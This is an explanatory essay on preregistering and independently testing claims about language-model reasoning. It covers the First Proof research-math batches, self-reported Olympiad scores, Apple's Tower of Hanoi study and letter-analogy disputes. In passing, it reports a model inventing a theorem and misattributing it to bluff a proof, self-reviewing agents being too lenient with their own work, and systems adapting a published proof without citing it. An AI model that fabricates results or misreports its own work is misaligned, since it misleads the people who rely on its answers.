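Several language model studies from 2026 disclose their departures in enough detail to judge them. One common problem is seeing data before registering the plan. Kurtulush registered on the OSF on 9 May, after seeing one model's accuracy on two of the five benchmarks, and said so in the registration. Readers can check whether this mattered by excluding that model. The main prediction was that written reasoning would help most on problems with many dependent steps. For the other two models, reasoning raised scores on the two mathematics benchmarks by 54 to 60 points, so the early look can't explain the result.

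Kurtulush also missed a registered target. The plan assigned each benchmark a single type of computation, such as a chain of arithmetic steps. To check these labels, Kurtulush had another language model classify individual problems. The plan called for agreement of at least 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.293, and on one science benchmark the model's classifications matched the plan's label for only 1.5% of problems.

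Kurtulush disclosed that the study had missed its registered target, kept the labels as a rough description and argued that the hypotheses depended only on how many steps each benchmark requires. That seems reasonable, but Kurtulush made the argument after seeing the result. The classifications also led Kurtulush to give the programming benchmark the same depth as the mathematics ones when testing whether deeper benchmarks gain more from reasoning. The correlation was 0.66. It would have been 0.83 if programming had stayed at the intermediate level set in the plan, so the change worked against the hypothesis. A registered target is more useful if the plan also states what happens when the study misses it.

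Chen and colleagues twice departed from their plans because of money. The plan for one experiment set a spending limit of $1.00, but the program checked it only before each run of 30 steps. Calls to a reasoning model cost about ten times what they had expected, and spending reached $1.20. After seeing some summary counts, but before the next stage began, they amended the plan to raise the limit to $1.75 and halve that stage. They later replaced the experiment with a new one. In another round, the account ran out after 179 of about 2,484 planned calls. They released those answers without analyzing them, so they had no temptation to stop at a convenient point.

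Chen and colleagues also registered two follow-up tests after seeing related results on the same data. They call these preregistered follow-ups rather than independent confirmations, which is fair because a researcher who has seen how a model behaves on 120 prompts can make a good guess at the result of a slightly different test on the same prompts.

Xu and Chen had the strictest rule for changes. After freezing a plan, they could change the code only if the prompts, answer parsing, scoring and order of calls stayed the same. They also had to write a note and do a trial run to prove that the prompts were identical. Any other change required a new registration. But they once let a run continue after a registered check required them to stop. They also found that one of their decision rules was ambiguous, and chose an interpretation after seeing the outputs. That choice changed one verdict from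 "inconclusive" to "fails", and they report the totals under both interpretations.

Xu and Chen's fourth study tested whether an unbalanced set of examples leads a prompt search to neglect the less common answer. They should have recorded hashes of the exact prompts before the first call of the replication stage, but didn't. They noted this only after they knew the results, and then downgraded every result in the study from confirmatory to descriptive. Nothing suggests that the prompts changed, but Xu and Chen could no longer prove that they hadn't. The downgrade meant giving up a stronger claim, because the estimates were in the same direction in all four comparisons.

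A study can also break a rigid rule in a way that has no bearing on the result. Panossian's plan allowed each run one attempt. Three runs timed out while a program was verifying the study's own timestamp files, before it had read any data, and Panossian repeated them. One of the 13 validity checks for that stage therefore failed. Panossian reported this failure along with the main negative finding, that the study met only 19 of its 108 registered criteria. Panossian also reprinted the sealed plan unaltered, including statements that later became false, on the grounds that a preregistration is worthless if it is edited to match its outcome.

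Following a plan exactly doesn't make a result correct if the frozen code has a bug. Xu and Chen began their project after auditing an earlier prompt search that seemed to have greatly improved a small model. The program had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the earlier conversation. A repeat test on new data also showed the improvement, but it used the same program. They later inserted known defects into a test pipeline one at a time and repeated each test with the defect still in place. The repeat clearly reproduced the false result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, though in 7 of those 9 the way they had defined the defect made this likely. A claimant and a skeptic should therefore both read a sample of the exact text sent to the model before they freeze the code.

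The parties could adopt Xu and Chen's rule for their own departures and let the judge decide on any change the rule doesn't cover. The judge should decide before seeing the scores whenever possible. If the scores are already known, the judge can work out the verdict with and without the change, publish both, and call the test undecided if they differ.

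## Handing the test to a neutral party

A registered plan offers less protection when one side also runs the test and reports the result. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both ran their own tests and reported the results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that a correct proof was valid whether a student or a model had written it, but that the organizers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped.

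Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used an example on Mastodon to explain why test conditions matter. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions, offers hints, lets all six students work together and submits only their best answer. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the usual rules might then win gold. Choosing the best answer would help a great deal on its own, just as extra attempts raise a model's pass@k. Tao warned against comparing models with each other, or with the students, unless the test followed a controlled method that the competing teams had not chosen themselves. He also said he would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

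The 2025 scores are now out of date. AFP reported in July 2026 that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad. Tao's objection applies to those scores too, if the companies ran their own systems.

A neutral tester can keep the problems secret, run each system without its developers' involvement, publish the complete logs and hide the systems' names from the graders. The fullest example so far is First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics.

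### The first batch

First Proof began in February 2026, when 11 mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They kept their unpublished answers encrypted for a week while anyone could try the questions with an AI system. Scientific American reported that the rules barred human mathematical input. But participants ran their own systems, and the organizers neither enforced the rules nor graded participants' answers.

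In the organizers' trials, the best public models had proved two of the ten statements, and outside groups using public models proved one more. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, the two companies had at least partly solved eight problems.

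OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" of a model that was still in training. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts. They first thought their proof for problem 2 was probably right, but later concluded it was wrong. Google's team said its method involved "absolutely no human intervention".

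Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objected that OpenAI's human input was strictly against the rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already acknowledged that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", as The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported.

OpenAI had disclosed the help, but how much difference it made remained unknown. Someone who suggests retrying a strategy has already judged it promising, and that judgment can be a large part of solving a research problem. OpenAI published prompts meant to simulate its staff's exchanges with the model, but nobody can tell from a reconstruction what the model would have done alone. The successes also came from several versions of the model, which solved two problems early in the week and at least three more as training continued. Google claimed full autonomy,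 which would make its result easier to interpret, but the organizers could not verify the claim.

The companies' lead over the public efforts could therefore have come from better models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician and one of the organizers, concluded that First Proof had to run any non-public model itself, because "otherwise, it's not clear what we're testing".

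### How the second batch worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers went further in the second batch and ran every system themselves. They accepted only systems that used models available to the public by May 28, 2026. A system could be a single prompt or a harness that called several models, but its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, logs and answers. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* noted that Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent. The results therefore can't show what the companies' strongest private systems could do.

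Four systems took part. Each received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return written proofs of up to 12 pages, with no further interaction. They had to log their token use, but there was no limit on it.

First Proof rented a fresh cloud machine for each system, installed the developers' code, started the run and shut the machine down afterwards. The systems could call the models and fetch papers from the internet. The organizers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed". They could not fully guarantee it because the models still ran on the companies' servers. The machines cost less than $35 in total, so this part of the method is affordable even for a small dispute.

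The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them graded each solution. They could rate it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A rating of essentially flawless or minor revisions counted as a pass. The organizers considered an error minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

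On June 10, First Proof published the problems, solutions, referee reports, decisions, code and logs. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

### Results and costs

One run failed, so the four systems produced 39 solutions to the ten problems instead of 40. The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the problems had at least one passing solution.

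| System | Main model | Problems passed | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6, with one failed run | 18.9 million | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 20.1 million | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 0.5 million | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.4 million | $1,014 (estimated) |

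The UCLA harness, which had Tao among its principal investigators, cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to its base model and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the single prompt did not, spending $712 and $313 on them, compared with $16 and $11 for the single prompt. A failure on a ten-dollar attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. But spending more did not always help. ProofCouncil spent $951 on a geometry problem that no system solved.

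Ten problems are too few for a precise ranking. If they were a random sample from a larger family, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of a system that passed six would run from 26% to 88%. Each system also ran only once, so nobody knows how much its score would change on a second run.

The contributors had registered statements about the difficulty of their problems before the test, but human effort was a poor guide to the results. Two mathematicians reported four to five months of serious work on their lattice problem and a related conjecture, and two systems solved the problem essentially flawlessly. The geometry problem that no system solved had taken its author about two weeks, at a third of the author's time. A score of six out of ten therefore can't be converted into a level of human expertise.

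### Weak points of the second batch

The contributors had first tried their problems on several current models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers dropped two problems after these trials, and none of the models solved any of the ten that remained. This screening lowered the scores, though probably not by much. If the two dropped problems had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved both, it would have passed 8 of 12 instead of 6 of 10.

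Screening can also make comparisons unfair. Momus depended on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. The contributors had not tried GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model in the other three systems, because no available terms prevented the company from keeping the problems. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead may therefore be slightly exaggerated. Its five passes also show that a failed short trial establishes little, since the closely related GPT-5.5 had solved none of the ten in 30 minutes.

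The failed run also affected the ranking. Errors from OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil with no answer to the lattice problem. The organizers got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer on a separate retry, and the referees rated it essentially flawless. ProofCouncil would have led by six to four if neither system had received a retry, and probably by seven to five if both had, since the organizers thought it would plausibly have solved the problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the same ranges, six to seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT, but attributed them to borderline grades. First Proof later implied that ProofCouncil had passed seven problems, although the published decisions list six. A rule for failed runs, written in advance and applied to every system, would have prevented this confusion.

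Momus's developers also reported that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or a timing bug that corrupted the run. Momus's single pass is therefore very weak evidence about what Gemini 3.1 Pro could do in a working harness.

The test had no token cap, so it compared whole systems, each with its own model, harness and spending. Someone choosing a system may want this comparison, but it doesn't meet the equal-effort rule for claims that one model reasons better than another.

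Keeping the problems secret prevented the models from memorizing the solutions, but they could still borrow heavily from published proofs of similar results. Richard Schwartz, who wrote Problem 2, based it on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. Three systems passed by adapting his proof, in places line by line, and two of them did not cite his paper. Recognizing that an old argument applies and translating it correctly is useful, but it is a different ability from finding the central idea. A protocol for a claim about original reasoning would have to exclude problems this similar to published ones, or report them separately.

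Despite the borderline grades, the referees agreed on whether to pass 38 of the 39 solutions, according to the votes listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The exception was the UCLA system's answer to problem 7, which the editors passed although one of three referees wanted major revisions. The editors knew which system had written each solution, but with only one split vote they had little opportunity to favor any system. The votes were not fully independent, however, because the referees worked together in person and could ask each other mathematical questions.

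The referees' judgment mattered more on problem 3, which asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The human solution proved the inequality only for probabilities below 10^−46. ProofCouncil did not find that result, but it settled other cases correctly, and the referees passed its answer. Nobody had a complete answer, so the referees had to decide how much progress was enough. Counting only complete solutions would lower ProofCouncil's score to five.

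First Proof also accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI, which had a system in the test, and from Anthropic, which did not. It used the money to create problems and assess solutions, including research funds for the referees, but not to pay the editors or directors. The hidden names and published reports make it hard for a donor to influence the grade of a particular solution, but they offer less protection for the eligibility rules or the choice of problems. Nothing suggests that this kind of influence occurred, but a test that settles a dispute with a company would be more convincing if the company's opponents had also approved the rules.

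### The third batch

The organizers ran the third batch in October 2026 with five systems, ten new problems and the same 24-hour limit. They allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, instead of eight. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with poor citations no longer received the same rating as a proof with a small mathematical error. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero.

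In the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was instructed not to return until it had a complete proof. On the geometry problem, it invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. Scoring a right answer 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −1 discourages such bluffing, because a system should then submit only when its answer is more likely right than wrong. If the score is just the number of problems passed, a system gains nothing by leaving a blank, because blanks and wrong answers both count as failures.

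First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system.

| System | Main models | Web search | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with three others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra with one prompt (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
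| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | No | 0 |

Every problem had at least one passing solution. The top three systems all used GPT-6 Astra, yet their scores ranged from four to nine. MerLean did worse than a single prompt to one of its own models, so an elaborate harness can apparently make a model perform worse as well as better. Each system ran only once, so some of the difference may be chance. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and the single prompts to GPT-6 Astra cost $36.

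Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems, and three passed. Its score doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 could have solved any of the other five. For a mathematician who has to read the proofs, a system that withholds doubtful ones may be more useful than its score suggests.

First Proof concluded that open-weight systems, whose models anyone can download, are far behind. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Humanize's zero and GPT-6 Astra's seven. But the test included only one open-weight system, which ran without web search, so we can't tell whether the model, the harness or the lack of search was responsible. Ten failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for failed prompts. First Proof will test open-weight systems separately in its next batch, planned for January 2027, to study how they fail.

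The announcement also says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A rise from five passes to seven on different sets of ten problems could also easily happen by chance alone.

### When developers run the test themselves

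A claim about how often a model solves problems usually needs a neutral tester, but a claim that it can solve a particular problem doesn't, because a correct proof settles the theorem no matter who ran the model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved 372 long-standing problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve. The successes are strong evidence of what the model can do, but without the list of failures, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problems it usually solves.

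First Proof's published problems also let developers repeat the test under conditions they choose. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on UCLA's Moonshot Harness, ran a newer system called Ansatz on the second batch in September 2026 and counted ten passes out of ten. Eight were complete solutions from the first run. The ninth came after they lifted the time limit and intervened once, and the tenth was a partial answer to problem 3. A language model judged the proofs, not expert referees. The human solutions had also been public for three months, although the researchers turned off web access. They disclose all this and say their results differ from expert validation. Their score is therefore not comparable with those of the four original systems.

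Their study also gives some evidence for independent grading. In one variant of Ansatz, the agents that wrote the proofs also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831 submitted steps and results. A fresh reviewer using the same model then checked 206 of the accepted ones and rejected 20. As a result, the researchers withdrew one of their seven claimed solutions. The 206 were not a random sample, and the fresh reviewer could also be wrong, but the agents had clearly been too lenient with their own work.

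## Two past disputes worked through under a protocol

First Proof set its rules before it ran any system. In two well-known disputes about reasoning, one over puzzles and the other over letter patterns, critics objected to the rules only after the results were published. Agreeing on a plan beforehand would have prevented only some of these objections.

### Apple's puzzle experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They did the work at Apple, and newspapers covered it widely that June. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

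- In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
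- In Blocks World, a player restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each Claude or DeepSeek answer could use up to 64,000 tokens. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size at temperature 1 and did not allow tools. A simulator checked every move. Any illegal move made an answer fail, but a solution did not have to be the shortest possible.

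On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than models with it. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight. The first wrong move typically came near move 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and near move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were far below the limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

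Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop general reasoning abilities beyond certain levels of complexity. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented the result as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models can't reason reliably about problems unlike their training data.

A registered plan would have cleared up two details. The first is how to count answers that didn't follow the required format. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks, but a score based on 25 answers has to be a multiple of 4%. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out the misformatted answers, which may be why the score was based on a different total. The second detail is temperature, which mattered a great deal in Blocks World, although the paper describes the delay in collapse as slight. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at 4 blocks at temperature 0 and at 30 blocks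 at temperature 1.

### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Alex Lawsen ran the experiments, and the model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

The clearest objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted every answer as a failure. A short program could have caught this for six pairs by checking every possible arrangement almost instantly, since twelve people and a boat can be split between two banks in at most 2^13 = 8,192 ways. Apple's revised paper leaves these cases out.

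The impossible cases don't explain all the River Crossing failures, since Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a case that takes only 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran solvable cases ten times each on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

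The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so repeating the same two trips gets everyone over in 197 crossings. As *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) points out, solution length depends on both the number of pairs and the size of the boat, so a plan has to state both.

Lawsen also noticed that Shojaee and colleagues prompted models for the shortest sequence of moves in Blocks World, while their simulator accepted any solution. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a much harder task than the one they scored. The revised prompt requires only a sequence of moves.

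Lawsen's main objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. To move the largest disk, a player must first move the *n* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. The shortest solution therefore has

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1 moves.

Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move, so writing the list once takes about 10(2^*n* − 1) tokens. The last column of the table gives the chance of an error-free list if a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

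| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

A single list first exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 disks. But Apple's prompt also told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. If a model writes the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer, it runs out of room at 12 disks. If it rewrites the whole list so far after every move, it needs

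10(1 + 2 + … + *M*) = 5*M*(*M* + 1) tokens,

which is 20,160 for six disks and 81,280 for seven. The same token limit therefore allows 12, 11 or 6 disks, depending on how one reads a sentence in the prompt.

Lawsen at first assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves after every move, which would have explained the collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models didn't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Writing the eight-disk list twice takes about 5,100 tokens, or 8% of the token limit, so the limit can't explain failures at that size.

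Lawsen then argued that models stop early on their own, and cited an answer from another replication in which the model stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain an illegal move about a fifth of the way through an eight-disk solution.

Finally, Lawsen asked four models for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen doesn't report the number of trials but says there were too few for a strong statistical test. The recursive solution is also a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Apple had already tested the case where a model knows the algorithm by including it in some prompts, and the models still made mistakes when carrying it out.

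### Replications of the Tower of Hanoi result

Later studies changed how much of the solution a model had to write at once.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) first repeated the original test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer hit the limit, but accuracy still collapsed. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Performance got worse, and the models often got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each setup only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

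Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a few moves per prompt, each time continuing from where it left off. It failed consistently at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, also asked for one move at a time, but solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The harness kept sampling until one proposed move had three more votes than any other, and it discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted.

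If a model gets a move right with probability *p* and all its mistakes agree with one another, the chance that a lead of *k* votes picks the right move is

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing all 20 disks is about 99.9%. Without voting, it is practically zero. The formula assumes independent errors, but in practice some positions were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

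| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Write the whole list in one answer | Collapse at about 8 disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Write a few moves per prompt | Consistent failure at about 8 disks |
| Su and colleagues | Make one move per tool call, with the full history | Collapse at fewer disks than with a whole list |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Follow a given strategy for one move per call, with voting | 20 disks solved |

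"The model made one move at a time" describes both the worst and the best of these results, so a registration would also have to specify who supplies the strategy, how much history the model receives and whether the harness may use voting.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for the cause of the collapse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution. They numbered the disks at random so that a memorized list wouldn't help, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew.

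Their explanation is that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has one parameter for the noise, *r*, and another for the number of directions that errors can take. With two directions, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Under this formula, a model with 94% accuracy at one size would fall to 50% with one more disk, 16% with two more and 4% with three more. If every move had the same independent chance of error, accuracy at those four sizes would be 71%, 50%, 25% and 6%. Accuracy can therefore collapse steeply without any sudden change in how the model works.

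The formula fitted the results well on Tower of Hanoi and most of the other tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit is also only indirect evidence for a mechanism. Much stronger models have since replaced all those named here, so these results are poor evidence about what current models can do.

### A specimen registration for the Tower of Hanoi

The registration below is an illustration that nobody has filed or run. The claimant says a model can carry out a long solution in writing, and the skeptic says it can't.

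| Term | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | One dated release of one model can write out a correct eight-disk solution. The claimant predicts at least 80% correct, the skeptic at most 20%. |
| Disk counts | 5, 8 and 10 disks, with 20 problems each. The judge's program numbers the disks at random and picks the starting and target pegs. |
| Prompts | Six wordings that explain the rules but give no strategy, with one drawn at random per problem. Each asks for every move and accepts any correct solution. |
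| Permitted answer forms | List test: every move, as disk, starting peg and target peg. Program test: a Lua function that prints the solution to one of 20 further problems with 15 disks. The model has no tools in either test. |
| Tokens | 64,000 per answer, hidden reasoning included |
| Attempts | One answer per problem |
| Scoring | A simulator accepts an answer if every move is legal and all the disks end on the target peg. Shortened, unreadable and unfinished answers count as wrong, and the log records the reason. |
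| Verdict rule | At eight disks, 13 or more correct supports the claimant, 7 or fewer supports the skeptic, and 8 to 12 is undecided. The program test has the same pass marks and a separate verdict. |
| No verdict on the list test | The model solves fewer than 16 of the five-disk problems, or the token limit cuts off more than one eight-disk answer. |

Twenty problems are enough because the predictions are far apart. If the true rate is 20% or 80%, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 0.002% and the chance of an undecided result is about 3%. If the true rate is 50%, the result would be undecided 74% of the time.

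Random numbering makes memorized lists less useful, but it also gives the model something extra to keep track of. The five-disk problems check whether this extra demand causes errors. A model that can't complete 31 moves with unfamiliar numbers may be having trouble with the numbering rather than the length. The ten-disk results have no pass mark and show how quickly accuracy falls.

The token limit has room for 25 eight-disk move lists, so a claimant who signed this plan could hardly blame a failure on the length of the answer. The parties could also ask for the position after every move, as in *LEAD* (2026), to separate badly chosen moves from mistakes in tracking the disks. That would make the answers longer, so the parties would need to recalculate the token limit.

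Going by the published results, DeepSeek-R1 would probably have failed the list test in 2025, and the models in Lawsen's trial would probably have passed the program test. The parties should therefore record beforehand what they would conclude from that combination of results. They might agree that the model can state a correct method but can't carry it out in writing for 255 moves, a conclusion compatible with both sides' evidence in 2025.

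### Letter strings and altered alphabets

The other dispute began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem without worked examples, often as well as people or better. One kind used strings of letters. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", what does "i j k" change to? The usual answer is "i j l", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

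GPT-3 might have learned such patterns from its training data, where the ordinary alphabet is extremely common. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), tested this with a made-up alphabet and larger steps. If the alphabet begins "g t b q m", then "g t b" changes to "g t q" with a step of one and to "g t m" with a step of two. They altered six types of problem in this way, including sorting letters and removing a repeated letter. GPT-3 failed on simple variations, while people continued to do well.

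Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using some alphabets with letters out of order and others made of symbols. According to a review, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), they tested 136 people along with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People did significantly better than any of the models, whose scores fell when the alphabet changed even slightly.

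Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether a model understood the basics of an unfamiliar alphabet, which helps to separate difficulty with the alphabet from difficulty with the analogy. For symbol alphabets, each score on the simplest problems came from 40 answers, and each score on problems with one added complication came from 420. At 50% accuracy, the margins of error would be about 15 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

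Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. A model learns in training that *d* follows *c*, but it has to work out each letter's position in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 solved the shuffled problems roughly as well as people when it could run code to count, and did significantly worse without code, consistent with the critics' results.

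This is good evidence that GPT-4's failures had something to do with counting. But a program could also try out several rules and keep the one that fits the example, which would be part of solving the analogy. A plan could have limited the model to a function that returns a letter's position, or required the judge to read the code.

A simpler control needs no code. The tester prints a number beside each letter of the shuffled alphabet, so the model can read off positions. If *o* is the model's accuracy with the ordinary alphabet, *s* its accuracy with the shuffled one and *n* its accuracy with the shuffled and numbered one, then the share of the gap due to finding positions is

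(*n* − *s*) / (*o* − *s*).

Suppose the three scores were 90%, 50% and 80%. Numbering would then have closed 75% of the gap. With 200 problems in each condition, the 30-point gain would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The tester should also number the ordinary alphabet, in case numbers help with letter problems in general. Webb, Holyoak and Lu could have predicted that numbering would close nearly all of the gap and their critics that it would close almost none, and the result would have counted against one side.

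Another study makes counting a less convincing explanation. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and 55 runs each of Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. All were given the same problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of ten symbols. Children and adults easily transferred their skill to the Greek alphabet and the symbols, but the models did not. A list of ten symbols leaves far less to count than a shuffled alphabet of 26 letters.

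The parties also need to agree on how to score letter strings. In the study's example, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the task is to apply the same change to "p q r s". Most people would answer "p q r t", but "p q r d" also follows a consistent rule, which is to replace the last letter with *d*. The parties could accept only the usual answer, or any answer that follows a rule on an agreed list. They would have to use the same answer key for people and models.

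There seems to be no published test of altered alphabets on the leading models of late 2026. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a related result on letter counting. Across six models and 3,000 answers in each mode, accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning effort. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either mode. If counting was the only obstacle, such models should now solve shuffled-alphabet analogies without code. That prediction would be easy to register and test, but the counting result comes from only five items, and the task doesn't involve finding positions in an unfamiliar alphabet.

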